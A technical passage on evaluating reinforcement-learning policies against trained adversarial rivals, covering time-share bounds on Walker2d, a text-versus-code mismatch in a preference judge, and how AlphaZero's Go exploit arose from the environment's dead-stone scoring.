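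The judge compares only the classes, so three time shares contain all the information it uses. Let h, f and s be the shares of time that the policy spends in the high, fast and stable classes. High beats fast, fast beats stable, and stable beats high, so the margins over the policy are

- always high: f − s
- always fast: s − h
- always stable: h − f

Every rival policy divides its time among these classes, so its margin is a weighted average of the three values. The gap is therefore at most the largest of them. This is the simple upper bound used for small problems, applied to classes instead of individual states and actions.

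| High | Fast | Stable | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.3 |
| 45% | 20% | 35% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Swapping the shares of fast and stable raises the bound from 0.2 to 0.3, although a bar chart would look equally uneven. Shares of 45, 20 and 35 are each closer to a third overall than 50, 30 and 20, but have a higher bound. In all the uneven rows, the strongest class against the policy is stable, and a robot can stay in that class for most of a run by standing upright, so the bounds should be close to the true gaps. Judging policies by how even their bars look could therefore rank them wrongly. A safer rule is that the gap is at most 0.1 if every share is within 5 percentage points of a third.

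Colaço Carr and colleagues report that the policies divided their time more evenly among the three classes as the estimated gap shrank. They present this as agreement between the two trends and don't calculate a bound from the shares of time. As with Reacher, such a bound would apply to the returned policy only if the shares came from that policy.

The bound can be far too high if one class is hard to reach. Suppose the robot can be fast at most 20 percent of the time but can otherwise divide its time freely. The only optimal shares are then 0 percent high, 20 percent fast and 80 percent stable. Being stable is a good choice because it loses only to being fast, which no rival can be more than 20 percent of the time. The time-share bound for this optimal policy is still 0.8, because it allows for an impossible rival that is always fast. An evaluator who expected a third of the time in each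 class would also reject the policy. The reported move towards even shares suggests that Walker2d has no restriction this severe.

The text and the code also describe different rules for Walker2d. The main text says that the judge prefers whichever moment is better on two of the three features, but the code compares only dominant features. Consider these two moments:

| | Height | Speed | Stability | Class |
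|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | High |
| Moment B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Fast |

The code ranks A above B because high beats fast, while the two-out-of-three rule ranks B higher because it is better on speed and stability. Under that rule, a robot with the top score on all three features could never lose a comparison, so an optimal policy might not need to divide its time among them. The expectation that it spends a third of its time on each follows from the code but not from the description in the main text.

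### Reading the rival's games

Evaluators can also study a successful rival's games to learn how it wins. Timbers and colleagues did this for Go, where the rival they trained found a highly effective exploit against their version of AlphaZero, no matter how many search simulations AlphaZero used. The game record showed that the exploit relied on how their Go environment scores a finished game.

Human Go players remove dead stones, those that could not escape capture, before counting the score. Most computer Go environments leave these stones on the board and count them. In the example from Timbers and colleagues, the rival did not pass until the board was almost full. Both players then passed, ending the game, and the environment awarded the win to the rival. Human players would have removed the dead stones and scored the game as a win for AlphaZero.

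AlphaZero kept predicting a win until the end of the game. Its network gave passing a very low probability, so its search did not explore passing until the last moves. The network then valued the pass at 1.0, a certain win. In one instance, a longer search lowered this value to 0.23, but the search had already tried the pass so many times that AlphaZero chose it anyway. The researchers' best guess is that the program had seen such boards only at the very start of its self-play training and had since forgotten that they lead to a loss.

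The game record shows that the rival succeeds because of a weakness in how AlphaZero decides when to pass. The weakness is real under the environment's rules, but we can learn little from it about the rest of AlphaZero's play. A developer who cares about human rules could find this rival's margin under them by rescoring the same games with the dead stones removed. Estimating the gap under those rules would require training another rival with the new scoring.

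Judges for robot tasks can have similar loopholes. The best rival to the Walker2d policy with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent probably just stands upright. After watching it, a designer might decide to change the judge instead of the policy.

Game records can also help explain why a rival fails. In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained rivals against several saved versions of their AlphaZero program. The method found an exploit against the version from 50,000 training steps, but not against versions from 100,000 steps or later. The researchers believe the rivals facing these later versions never found a way to win, so they had nothing to learn from. Game records with no wins for the rival would support this explanation.

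The failure is weak evidence that the later versions had small gaps. With its search, the chess program could beat the standard program Stockfish only up to level 5, so better opponents probably existed.

### Catching a failed rival

The strongest reason to check trajectories is that doing so can reveal a failed rival with little computation. The evaluator has already stored runs of the policy to train the rival, so calculating time shares requires no new simulation, whereas training another rival on Walker2d could take a million steps.

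Suppose a rival trained against the policy with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent achieves a margin of only 0.02. A robot that stood upright would have a margin of nearly 0.2, so the rival's margin is only a small part of the gap. The evaluator can confirm this by programming a controller that stands still and scoring it with the judge. If the controller works, its margin replaces 0.02 as the lower bound.

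If the policy's shares are instead 35, 33 and 32 percent, the upper bound is 0.02. No rival could have a larger margin, so it hardly matters whether the rival learned well. Both conclusions assume enough runs to measure the shares accurately. Taking the largest of several noisy differences tends to overstate the bound, but with too few runs the measured shares can also be more even than the true ones.

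If a rival scores above the upper bound, that also reveals an error. The rival may fit chance patterns in the stored runs, or the judge's code may be wrong. For example, if a Reacher policy traces an even circle with its arm fully extended, an estimated gap of 0.7 cannot be right under the ideal rule and would suggest a fault like the one in the printed Reacher code.

This approach could also help determine whether the trained rivals were equally good against all three algorithms, the main uncertainty in the comparison with SPO. For Walker2d, Colaço Carr and colleagues could calculate the time-share bound for each of the 150 policies they evaluated and compare it with the rival's margin. If the margins fell much further below the bound for Hedged Policy Iteration than for SPO, part of Hedged Policy Iteration's apparent advantage might come from weaker rivals. The bound could also be looser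 for some policies, so the researchers would still need to test a few of them with new rivals.

### What the plots can miss

The check works best on rules that researchers have made symmetric. If high beat fast by only 0.5 on Walker2d and the other two margins stayed at 1, the optimal shares would be 40 percent high, 40 percent fast and 20 percent stable. A policy that spent a third of its time in each class would have a gap of up to 0.17. The evaluator can still calculate the optimal shares for three classes, but a judge that learned its preferences from human comparisons may not have any classes or symmetry. Then the evaluator doesn't know what optimal behavior looks like, so it can't tell whether the policy is getting closer to it.

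Plots also leave out information that the judge uses. The Reacher plot shows the fingertip, but the judge compares the angle of the first joint. When the arm is bent, the same fingertip position can come from two angles of that joint, depending on which way the elbow points. A plot can also leave out timing. Swamy and colleagues asked for high reward with a limit on the last quarter of a run, and a plot that pooled all the moments could not have shown whether the policy met that limit. The end-point plot for Ant avoids this problem because the judge uses only the end of each run.

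Another weakness is that the same researchers usually write the preference rule, choose which feature to plot and decide whether the plot matches the estimate. Neither robot study describes a numerical standard for agreement set in advance. Without one, researchers can count a rough circle as success and an incomplete one as progress. They could reduce this risk by choosing a measure beforehand, such as the share of time spent in the most-visited half-circle, and reporting it for every seed. They could also ask someone who doesn't know the estimated gaps to rank the plots.

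Even when the trajectories and the estimates clearly show the same trend, the size of the gap remains uncertain. Suppose that during training a Walker2d policy's shares of high, fast and stable go from 85, 5 and 10 percent to 60, 10 and 30 percent. Its behavior becomes more even, and its gap falls from about 0.8 to about 0.5, since a rival that stands upright can nearly reach both bounds. If weak rivals give estimates of 0.4 and then 0.1, these match the improvement in the plot but are each about 0.4 too low.
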